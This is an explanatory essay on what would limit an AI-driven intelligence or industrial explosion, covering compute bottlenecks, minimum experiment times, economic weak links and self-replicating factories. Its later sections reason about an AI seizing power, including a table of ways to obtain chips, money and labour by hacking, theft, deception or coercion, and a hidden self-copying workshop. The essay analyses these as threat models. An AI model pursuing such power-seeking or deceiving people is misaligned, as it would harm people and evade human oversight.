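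Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software progress alone will multiply effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) at least 100,000-fold in under a year. In the example above, with β = 0.5, that would require a speed-up of about 630, and so a ρ of about −0.11 or closer to zero. If the speed-up were capped at 32, the same gain would take almost 20 years. The two sides may not be far apart, and Davidson says it is hard to know whether he disagrees with Epoch's overall conclusion.

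### What company data show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on AI companies. The data cover staff, wages, computing power and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 firm-years in total. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. The two inputs are substitutes if companies respond to such a change by shifting strongly towards computing, and complements if they keep using both in much the same proportions.

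When Whitfill and Wu measured raw computing power, they estimated that the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers was 2.58. At that value, chips and researchers would replace each other easily, and fixed computing power would impose no ceiling. When they instead counted the near-frontier experiments a company could run, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

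The same spending pattern produces both answers because computing got cheaper while frontier experiments got more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing as the price per unit fell, which is how buyers behave when one input can replace another. But training runs grew so fast that the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Spending a growing share on something that is getting more expensive suggests that the buyer cannot do without it.

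The data cannot show which way of counting is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. A constant error in that ratio would not matter, but they warn that the estimate for frontier experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much over time. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems fair.

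Even the bleaker estimate implies only a limit on the speed of progress. With an elasticity of zero, a million extra AI researchers would not make research any faster, and it would keep slowing as ideas got harder to find. An explosion would require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

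### Models from 2026

Later models include details that a single elasticity leaves out. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of computing. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. In simulations that draw the uncertain numbers at random, an explosion happens 49% of the time.

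Efficiency is the slower of the two in 80% of the simulations, and most of the uncertainty that Tadepalli can trace comes from how fast efficiency is improving. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress explode, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. But the model leaves out the computing power that AI researchers need for experiments, and covers only the power needed to run them. Adding this second scarce input would presumably lower the 49% figure.

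Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a more capable model has to help researchers before the process sustains itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and calculate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that a later model made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is probably an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain works out to only about 9% a point. They add that the gain per point has been rising, so the average may understate its current value.

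They describe growth below the threshold as "fizzling out". The term can mislead, because in their model AI keeps improving even as its percentage growth rate falls.

### Algorithms that need bigger machines

In one example from Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), by James Tillman and Davidson, fixed computing power can cap progress because some of the most important algorithms help only in large systems. The models discussed so far have assumed that a better algorithm helps at any scale. The paper mentions the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the mixture of experts, which uses only part of a network at a time. AI researchers with small experiment budgets might overlook such ideas, and a company without enough chips could not use them.

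Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose an AI's capability is C = T × min(A, T), where T is the computing power for training it, A is the quality of its algorithms, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. If T is 10, improving the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving them from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T² until researchers get more chips.

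This cap holds only while the supply of chips is fixed, and capability could rise suddenly if the supply grows. If the company has pushed A to 1,000 and then doubles its chips, capability jumps from 100 to 400 at once, because the company already has better algorithms than its old chips could make use of. A government that relied on scarce chips to hold AI back would have to worry about these unused algorithms.

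Real algorithms seem to fall between the extremes. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others which found that one stage of training became about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. Progress helps large systems more, but it also helps small ones, so capability growth would probably slow sharply on fixed chips but not stop.

### McGrew's one-time gain

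Bob McGrew, who used to run research at OpenAI, thinks automation will bring one large jump. InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of his interview on the No Priors podcast, reports his experience of running research in 2024. He says OpenAI was short of chips, suitable places to put them and networks to connect them, and hiring more engineers would not have solved the shortage. He calls it plainly wrong to reason that automating half of the researchers' work would double the speed of progress, automating 90% would make it ten times as fast, and automating 99% would make it a hundred times as fast.

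He estimates that companies now get about 35% of the discoveries they could get from their chips. Full automation might raise this to 90%, a gain he compares to the step from GPT-4o to reasoning models such as o3. Going from 90% to 99% would hardly matter. Developers would have reached the top of another S-curve, where gains level off, and would again be short of hardware.

The first step makes each chip about 2.6 times as productive, and the second adds another 10%. Perfect use would raise productivity by a factor of 2.9, which is lower than the ceiling Epoch's figure implies and far below 10, the lowest factor Davidson finds plausible. McGrew's number is an estimate, but it deserves some weight because he has run this kind of research at a leading company.

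The gain is also one-time only in a limited sense, because a company that uses its chips 2.6 times as well continues to do so every year, which permanently quickens its pace. According to the growth equation, its software would become 2.6 times better if β = 1, or 6.6 times better if β = 0.5, before growth fell back to its original rate, and it would keep improving after that.

Much depends on whether the amount of research a fully used chip can support stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues note that some improvements have a low ceiling. For example, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can be improved at most twofold. Other improvements go much further, and the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell about 700-fold in seven years. If AI researchers keep finding such large gains, a chip that was fully used last year can support many more experiments this year.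 McGrew's argument is strongest if automation mostly offers better use of existing methods.

### Measured acceleration

AI has already started to speed up AI research. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees, and METR published the results in November 2026. From its main measurement, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

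Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of it. Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

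METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which counts against the expectation that computing power would stop the process at the outset. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a speed limit would prevent compounding, and a doubling of the pace is too small to show whether there is one. In the table of ceilings, only the row with ρ = −1 rules out going much beyond twice the old pace.

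Computing power also wasn't fixed during the period that METR studied. AI companies have been adding chips rapidly, and a company that adds chips along with AI researchers may not notice a bottleneck that would appear if its chip supply stopped growing. Companies are also changing how they use their chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. AI researchers and their experiments use the same chips, so at some point running more AI researchers leaves less computing power for experiments.

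If the pace at Anthropic reached five or ten times its old level while its stock of chips barely grew, McGrew's estimate would be wrong and Epoch's would be much less plausible. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more direct test that could be run sooner, in which companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare how much they achieve. Since that would be expensive, they also propose using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

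## Experiments that take a minimum time

More chips would let an AI company run more experiments at once. But some experiments take a fixed time no matter how much equipment a laboratory has, because a cell has to divide or a patient has to fall ill. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, these waits add up.

Suppose a project needs 40 rounds of experiments. The experiments in a round can run at the same time because none depends on another's result. Each round takes 30 days in the laboratory, after which human researchers spend 60 days analysing the results and planning the next round. The table shows how long the project takes, and how long it would take if an AI did the analysis instantly, designed the experiments well enough to need only 10 rounds, or did both.

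| | Rounds | Days per round | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 40 | 90 | 9.9 years |
| Instant analysis | 40 | 30 | 3.3 years |
| Better design, analysis at human speed | 10 | 90 | 2.5 years |
| Better design and instant analysis | 10 | 30 | 300 days |

By Amdahl's law, faster thinking alone can make this project at most three times as fast. Needing fewer rounds makes it four times as fast even if the AI thinks no faster than a human, and the two improvements together make it up to twelve times as fast. The speedup therefore depends heavily on how many rounds a smarter mind could skip, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

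The total number of experiments matters much less than the number that must be done in sequence. If each of the 40 rounds contains 1,000 experiments, the project involves 40,000. Enough laboratories could finish them all in 30 days if the experiments were independent, whereas just 40 experiments of 30 days each take 3.3 years if they must be done one after another.

Researchers can sometimes finish in fewer rounds by running more experiments. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest effective dose of a drug among 1,000 possible doses, and each test takes 30 days. Testing the middle dose halves the range, so running one test at a time takes 10 rounds, or 300 days. Running nine tests at a time cuts the range to a tenth each round, so the search takes three rounds, or 90 days. Running 999 tests at once takes 30 days, but requires about 100 times as many tests as running them one at a time.

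That works because the chemist can list every useful test in advance. Suppose instead that a machine has ten stages, with ten possible designs for each, and nobody can test a stage until all the earlier ones work. Going stage by stage takes 10 rounds and at most 100 tests. Finishing in one round would mean building all ten billion combinations, unless the designer could rule out nearly all of them beforehand.

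### Ways to shorten the wait

An AI that thinks far faster than it can experiment has a strong reason to look for ways around the wait, and *If Anyone Builds It* lists several. Some experiments may be unnecessary because existing data or a simulation can supply the answer. However, Lee (2026) points out in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that simulation taught a robot to walk but works less well for many other tasks. The other suggestions are for experiments that somebody still has to run.

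Researchers can replace a slow test with a faster one that gives much the same answer. Even an unreliable test may do if it is quick and they can repeat it. If a test gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority of 11 such tests is right 92% of the time. But this calculation assumes that the tests err independently. If the quick test uses mice, and the drug being tested affects people differently, every repetition will give the same wrong answer. Researchers have to compare the quick test with the slow one to find out whether it is a good substitute. This comparison takes as long as the slow test, unless old records contain both results.

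Running tests in parallel helps when researchers know in advance what to test, as the chemist does, but it also requires somewhere to run them. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that progress in some technologies may not speed up until AI and robots have started to expand industry, because their experiments need physical infrastructure.

One experiment can also address several questions, though the data are then harder to interpret. A mind with thinking time to spare should usually accept that tradeoff. Engineers similarly pack as many experiments as they can into a space probe because each launch costs so much. But no amount of thinking can separate effects that the experiment has mixed together. If every patient in a trial takes the same two new drugs, the results can't show which drug caused a rash.

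Faster equipment helps most when the delay comes from the laboratory rather than from what is being studied. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a system that lets AI agents operate microscopes, robotic arms and other instruments in parallel and around the clock. It cuts the time needed to connect the equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes, but it doesn't make cells grow faster. Cells are also difficult to measure. According to Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn’t Need More Data*, a biologist's tools can be fast, keep the cell alive or measure many things at once, but no tool does all three. The best way to study a white blood cell measures 20,000 variables but kills the cell, so it can be done only once per cell.

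If Anyone Builds It goes further and asks whether an AI could order a bacterium that makes every drug the AI needs to test and responds to radio signals, so that the AI no longer has to wait for laboratory staff. Perhaps it could, but developing such a bacterium would presumably first take many rounds of ordinary, slow experiments.

Another option is to skip the test and build something that works whatever the result would have been. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of GPS satellites, which it says carried two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory of relativity and one that didn't. Covering every possibility is easy when there are only two, but three open questions with ten possible answers each make 1,000 combinations. The device may still fail if the true answer is not on the list.

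The site's main historical example is the Human Genome Project, which finished early after its methods improved. It supports the claims about parallel work and better equipment. But a genome stays the same while laboratories read it, and different laboratories can read different stretches at once. The project is therefore a poor guide to experiments where researchers must watch something change, or need one answer before they can ask the next question.

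Experiments on slow effects are the hardest to shorten. Watching 100,000 patients for one year produces as many patient-years of data as watching 10,000 patients for ten years, but only the longer study can detect a side effect that appears in the tenth year. Studies of ageing have the same problem. Short-lived animals or early chemical signs may provide hints, but researchers have to check these against people who have grown old. In his essay on The Technium, Kelly expects that achieving immortality would take many generations of experiments on living organisms before anyone experimented on humans.

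A test has to last about as long as the effect it is meant to detect, so these cases matter more for medicine than for an AI takeover. An AI trying to seize power would mostly care about effects within days or months, and might not mind side effects. It might still want to test anything that had to work the first time against opponents, and each test would give people another chance to notice. But the tests could be much shorter than Kelly's examples suggest.

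### When each round speeds up the next

AI research also consists of rounds, in which each system helps to build a better one. The rounds themselves might get shorter as the systems improve. Ord describes a toy model from 1985 by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed then also doubles the speed of the researchers. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on:

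2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After four years, infinitely many doublings have taken place. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The infinity is a sign that the model must break down at some point.

The original model breaks down if each round has a minimum time. Suppose no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings still take 46.5 months and make computers 32 times as fast. The sixth should take about three weeks but takes a month. After four years, when speed becomes infinite in the original model, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. But a year later, if chips had no physical limits, they would be about 260,000 times as fast.

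A minimum time per round rules out infinite growth by any given date because only finitely many rounds fit in before it. Ord proves more generally that infinite growth by a certain date requires the lengths of all the rounds to add up to a finite time and their gains to add up to infinity. Even if rounds keep getting shorter, their total length can be infinite. For example, if the first round takes one year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the total time grows without limit, so infinitely many rounds are never finished by any date. If the nth round instead takes 1/n² years, all the rounds finish in under 1.65 years, and gaining one unit per round would be enough to pass every finite level by then.

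Growth can be extremely fast without ever becoming infinite. The next table compares the steady and doubling growth from the earlier examples with an AI that squares its capability each round. All three systems start with 10 units, and each round takes six months.

| | Adds 10 units each round | Doubles each round | Squares each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 6 months | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| After 1 year | 30 | 40 | 10,000 |
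| After 2 years | 50 | 160 | 10¹⁶ |
| After 5 years | 110 | 10,240 | 10¹⁰²⁴ |

Growth in the third case is faster than any exponential. No real system could keep squaring its capability for long, but something other than the six-month wait would stop it.

The third case also shows why Ord separates generation time from doubling time. During the fourth round, that system's capability doubles about once a week on average. The doubling time keeps falling towards zero, but every round still takes six months. An observer who knew only the doubling time might conclude that growth was heading for infinity. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

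Real AI research contains many loops, some much longer than others. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Designing a better way to train the model takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the slower ones make no progress. He finds it plausible that an explosion would speed up as AI takes over the research, settle into fast exponential growth once the rounds reach their minimum length, and finally level off.

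The minimum length of a round ends the acceleration, but it can't make growth level off. That requires another limit, such as the best performance the hardware allows. This sequence also assumes that each round improves capability by a constant percentage, which Ord finds plausible but does not try to prove.

A minimum duration for experiments therefore limits how fast AI's power can grow, but doesn't by itself cap that power. A cap requires another cause, such as gains that shrink fast enough from one round to the next. For example, if the first round adds 10 units and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20, whether a round takes a month or a second.

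### Mathematics and proteins

In the autumn of 2026, AI produced results in two fields with very different waits to learn whether an idea works. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took on average about three hours of the computing that ordinary ChatGPT Pro users get. Almost all of the results came from a single AI agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that on 20 November an Anthropic employee working with the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

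None of this work needed a laboratory. About 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People also found mistakes quickly. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

OpenAI also tried its models on proteins, and announced on 24 November in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that they could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. The test was whether a small new protein would bind, or stick, to a chosen target protein. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, while specialised biology programs supplied the sequences and chose which candidates to test. In the laboratory, 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each of the five targets, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The specialised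 program RFdiffusion had a 19% success rate in its own original study. When GPT-6 started from antibodies that already worked, 66% to 70% of its redesigned versions still bound.

AI's success rate in mathematics was no higher. Leech and colleagues write that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems, which means it produced results on about 9% of them. The comparison is weak evidence about difficulty, since many of the mathematical problems had gone unsolved for decades and specialised programs could already design proteins that bind. But it shows that AI can make fast progress with a low success rate, as long as failures use few resources and are quick to detect. A failed proof uses some computing, while a failed protein also uses materials and a place in a laboratory, and nobody knows that it has failed until the test is over.

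However, a low success rate need not add many rounds of testing. If each design has an 11% chance of binding, independently of the others, a laboratory that tests 20 at once has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that works. Suppose a device needs five different parts of this kind. If the designer orders one version of each, the chance that all five work is about 1 in 65,000. With 40 versions of each, 200 in all, the chance of having at least one working version of every part is about 95%, still in one round. More rounds are needed when the parts have to work together, because nobody can test the whole device until the parts exist. The overnight scenario needs a set of proteins that assembles into a working machine almost at once, which requires far more than making a protein stick to its target.

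Computer tests can replace some of this laboratory work. 凤凰网 also reports that 43.7% of a newer OpenAI model's designs passed a computer test of whether they had the required shape, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. A company can run such a test far more often than a laboratory experiment, so designs should improve quickly by that measure. Only laboratory experiments can show whether the better scores mean that more proteins bind.

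Fast results do not automatically bring power either. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of the 372 results, though he expects that people who understood the new ideas would find valuable uses for some of them.

### How fast an AI can sense and act

Quinn thinks debates about AI takeoff pay too little attention to these differences between fields. People argue about the equation for self-improvement, but they could also disagree about how hard each science is, which philosophers of science have not found a good way to measure. Quinn observes that many people readily accept that AI could replace office workers or launch devastating cyberattacks, but can't picture it having a similar effect on biological weapons, robotics or nanotechnology. Quinn thinks they are missing the concept of sensor-actuator bandwidth,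 which is roughly how much an AI can do in the world, and learn from it, in a given time.

Quinn wrote the post quickly and gives no way to calculate this bandwidth, but the idea helps explain why people who agree about an AI's intelligence can disagree about how soon it would be dangerous. An AI that needed 40 rounds of trial and error would wait 40 seconds if each round took a second, and 3.3 years if each took 30 days. An AI that could get a design right in one round would wait at most 30 days in either case.

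An AI could also act through people. Kaufman (2026), in *Teleoperated Humans*, expects that in the near future computers will affect the physical world mostly by giving people instructions, as a navigation system does for a driver. Many tasks that are hard for robots are easy for people, and human helpers can get around many legal and social limits on what an AI may do itself. A thousand helpers could run a thousand experiments at once, but if the experiments depend on cell growth, the helpers would still have to wait for the cells to grow.

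How long an AI has to wait also depends on which fields it needs. An attempt to break into a computer can succeed or fail within seconds, so an AI can make thousands of attempts in a day. If it could get money, chips and human helpers that way, slow laboratory work would not hold back its rise until its plans depended on something new in the physical world.

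## Scarce resources that can be produced or replaced

A shortage caps an AI's power only if the AI can't make, buy or take the missing resource, or find a substitute for it. If it can do any of these, the shortage only delays it. The table gives examples for five things that an AI might lack.

| Missing | Make it | Buy it | Take it | Replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Build a chip factory | Rent it from a data centre | Break into other people's computers | Write software that needs fewer chips |
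| Money | Earn it with remote work | Borrow it | Steal it | Pay in favours or information |
| Copper | Open a mine | Order it | Seize a stockpile | Use aluminium |
| Labour | Build robots | Hire people | Deceive or coerce people | Redesign the job so that nobody has to do it |
| An experimental result | Run the experiment | Pay a laboratory | Steal the data | Simulate it, or design around the unknown |

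If the AI starts with almost nothing, such as one copy of itself on a rented server, replacing scarce resources is the easiest route, because it mostly takes thought and often needs nobody's consent. Buying takes money and a willing seller, but the seller has to agree only to the sale, not to the AI's plans, and each seller sees only one small order. Buying works much less well for a tenth of the world's chips than for a box of parts, since an order that large would drive up the price and make the news.

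An AI could take resources without their owners' consent, but the owners may notice and fight back. It can steal money or computing power over a network, but it would need people or machines on site to seize a copper mine. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a 2026 post by the physicist Damon Binder, compared humanity to unimportant native animals on a planet where someone is building automated factories. If the animals sit on something useful, the builder can trade with them, trick them, push them out or kill them, and the factories grow in every case. This holds for a builder who already has factories, but an AI without any would have to trade with people, trick them or persuade them to hand things over.

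Making things is the hardest route to start, because a mine or chip factory needs land, power, equipment and workers before it produces anything. It also matters most in the long run, because buying and stealing only move existing goods around. An AI that wanted far more chips or robots than the world now has would have to make them or get people to make them. Whether that is possible depends largely on human labour, which factories have never been able to produce.

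### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model what happens when machines can do most tasks but not all. The economy in their model consists of many tasks, each performed by people or machines. Every task is a weak link, meaning that nobody can skip it and that it limits total output however well the others go. The model uses the constant-elasticity formula that Davidson applied to AI research, with tasks in place of chips and researchers.

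Suppose that machines become infinitely good at some of the tasks and nothing else changes. Income then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of national income that now goes to those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. If σ is 0.5, infinitely productive software would make the United States about 2% richer. If σ is 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is less than 1%. They estimate that all the work people do at a computer makes up a third of national income. Doing that work infinitely well would raise income by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, raise it by half if σ is 0.5, and more than triple it if σ is 0.75.

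These figures leave out what the displaced workers do next. Imagine a firm with 100 workers and 20 tasks, five workers on each, whose product needs all 20 tasks in fixed proportions. Machines take over 19 of the tasks at no cost. Output stays the same if the 95 displaced workers go home, but if they all move to the remaining task, it rises 20-fold and then stops growing. Binder (2026) gives this reply to the weak-links argument in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, and adds that somebody will probably have automated the last task by the time production has grown 20-fold.

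National income is also a poor measure of power. An AI with unlimited software skill might be able to break into every bank and power station in the country, and this would not show up as growth. The 2% figure is good evidence that brilliant software alone would not make a country rich, but it is much weaker evidence about what the software or its owner could do to other people.

### When machines take over the weak links

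The bound holds only while the list of tasks done by people stays the same, and in the past that list kept getting shorter. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If people had kept doing all the tasks they did in 1950, while machines improved as they actually did, the sector would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then. So weak links have held back growth for as long as there have been machines, and most progress came from removing them one after another.

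Jones and Tonetti estimated automation by asking ChatGPT to list essential tasks and judge when machines took them over. In their main estimate, machines in private business improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do at theirs. If the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum would fall to 0.1 percentage points.

To look ahead, they let machines take over tasks in research as well as production, so that automation yields ideas and ideas yield more automation. They run the model with two sets of numbers:

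- If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth in income per person creeps up from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than they would have been at constant growth.
- If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite around 2060, but only if machines take over the last weak links.

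The infinity, like Solomonoff's doublings, is not a literal forecast. The two results differ mostly because of how fast machines improve. In private business, machines take over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, so the remainder halves about every 40 years. In computers, the rate is 4.2%, so the remainder halves in under 17 years.

Even in the slow simulation, growth eventually rises to 19% a year in the central version, where the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth explodes rather than settles if the strength of the feedback loop is above a threshold of 1. The estimate is 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. Since 0.95 is so close to 1, a modest error in the historical data could move even the cautious case over that threshold.

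### Objections to the model

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as an account of past automation but doubts that it describes AI. In the model, each new idea improves machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern, but in a real economy a task that was holding up everything else would attract enormous research effort. The model also lumps all ideas together, so it has no category for AI that improves AI. It leaves out digital workers too, who could multiply in a way that people can't, and Coey suggests adding them as a third kind of input with its own growth rate. He concedes that such extensions are much easier to propose than to build.

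One model of this kind may already exist. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes work by Davidson and others in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, provided automation advances fast enough.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, thinks nearly all of his disagreement with Jones is about when robots will be able to do general labour as well as a typical person. He expects such robots around the end of this decade and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, while Jones's slow case implies that they arrive in the 2040s or later. The elasticity matters in this model because the remaining tasks are done by people, who improve slowly. Once robots can do those tasks, it hardly matters how much a shortage of human labour would hold back the economy.

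McCluskey also questions which tasks are essential. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably keep for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten. National income includes all of these, but someone who only wanted to build more factories could do without the kindergarten, though doing without the electrician would be harder. Similarly, an AI seeking power would care about the weak links in its own supply chain, which might be fewer than those in an economy that serves people.

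### A task that no machine can ever do

Jones and Tonetti also run a version of their model in which people must always do 3% of the tasks. Machines become effectively infinitely productive at the other 97%, and growth then falls to the pace at which people improve at their own tasks, which is 0.5% a year in the model. This limits the speed of growth, but output per person would still double about every 140 years. If people stopped improving at their tasks, output per person would be capped.

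The model's formulas and its figures for 2023 determine the height of that cap. The table assumes that workers never get better than they were in 2023, σ is 0.3, and displaced workers move to the remaining human tasks.

| Share of all tasks that people must always do | Highest possible output per worker, compared with 2023 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3 times |
| 5% | 8.5 times |
| 3% | 18 times |
| 1% | 85 times |

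So a permanent weak link can still allow a very large economy. With 3% of tasks reserved for people, industry could grow 18-fold per worker before it stalled, enough to produce many robots and weapons. But people would have one advantage, because industry would still need their work. If they all refused, output would fall to zero.

A task that machines can never do doesn't always cap output. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, builds a model in which some physical tasks would take infinite computing power to automate. Workers then keep a fixed share of income forever. But Bara's main formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so plentiful mental work can make up for scarce physical work. If the two have equal weight, every quadrupling of computing power doubles output, without limit. Output is capped only if machines can never do some task and other work is a poor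 substitute for it, as in Jones and Tonetti's version.

It also matters whether a task is impossible to automate or only very expensive. In Bara's example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as replacing an hour of mental work. If computing power grows by about 22% a year, machines could take over all the mental work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. If it doubled every year instead, they could take over the physical work after about 27 years. Nobody has identified an industrial task that machines could not do in principle. People do every industrial task with bodies made of ordinary matter, which is a reason to doubt that such a task exists, but it doesn't guarantee that an affordable machine is near.

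### Machines that build machines

Another objection is that production involves an infinite regress, so it seems an AI could never start. To make robots, it needs a robot factory, which needs machine tools, which come from another factory, and so on.

The regress of needing machines to make machines would prevent production in a world without any, but in a world that already has some, it only limits how fast their number can grow. Suppose there are ten general-purpose machines. Two make four tonnes of steel each a year, and the other eight each turn one tonne of steel into one new machine. If one of the original ten wears out during the year, 17 are left at the end. With the same division of work and rate of wear, there are about 29 after two years and 2,000 after ten, so the stock doubles about every 16 months.

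The same example shows when a cap would appear. If machines wore out faster than they could build replacements, the stock would shrink. If each new machine needed one part that the system could not make, growth would stop when the parts ran out, unless somebody sold the AI more.

Real industry uses hundreds of kinds of machines, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such a system can grow. Binder applied his method to official American tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He replaced workers with robots and computers and assumed no new technology. For comparison, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, puts the doubling time of today's economy at about fifteen years. The estimate for redesigned production comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion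 Part 3*.

| Fully automated economy | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Present methods, all output reinvested | About 1 year |
| The same, with half of output going to consumers | 20 months |
| Robots and computing ten times as expensive, equipment used no more than today | Just over 2 years |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Production redesigned for machines | 4–8 months |

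Including the time needed to construct buildings lengthens the basic one-year estimate, but keeps it well under two years. Binder lists Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* among several earlier estimates that agree with his. Forethought also expects growth to speed up, with the number of robots doubling between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. One reader suggested that costs would fall faster than Forethought expects, because a superintelligence would learn more from each round of production than human engineers do. Another thought Forethought's shortest possible doubling time was too low for a factory that runs on solar panels. Such a factory cannot double until its panels have collected the energy needed to make the copy.

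MacAskill and Moorhouse give a wider range, from a few years down to months. They point out that a population of fruit flies can double its total weight in less than a week, so nothing in physics prevents complicated self-copying machinery from growing that fast. But flies grow by eating food that other organisms have already assembled, while a robot factory has to start from ore.

All these figures describe an economy in which machines already do everything. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of explosive growth and found no decisive evidence of it in July 2026. That is evidence against a transformation already being under way, but it doesn't test what would happen after full automation.

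### Starting small

An industry that copies itself can begin with a small investment, because exponential growth makes up for a small start. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* describes a scenario in which investors put part of each year's national income into a separate, fully automated sector. If they invest 13%, roughly what America now spends on buildings and equipment, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest 0.1%, which is 130 times less, doubling takes about twelve years, only seven years longer.

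A more detailed calculation in the same post covers the early years. Today's economy makes too few machines and too many consumer goods to grow fast, so it would first have to shift production toward machines. Electricity is the slowest essential industry to expand, because power stations need so much equipment. In the calculation, its output takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

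An AI might start with far less than 0.1% of national income. If it secretly owned a $10 million workshop that could copy itself every year, it would need about 22 doublings, and so 22 years, to match the value of American buildings and equipment, which is about $50 trillion. Even this estimate is too favorable to the AI, because no workshop of that size can make everything it uses. It would have to buy chips, bearings and chemicals from outside, and its growth would depend on the sellers until it had a complete supply chain of its own. The workshop would also have to stay hidden after it had grown to the size of a city.

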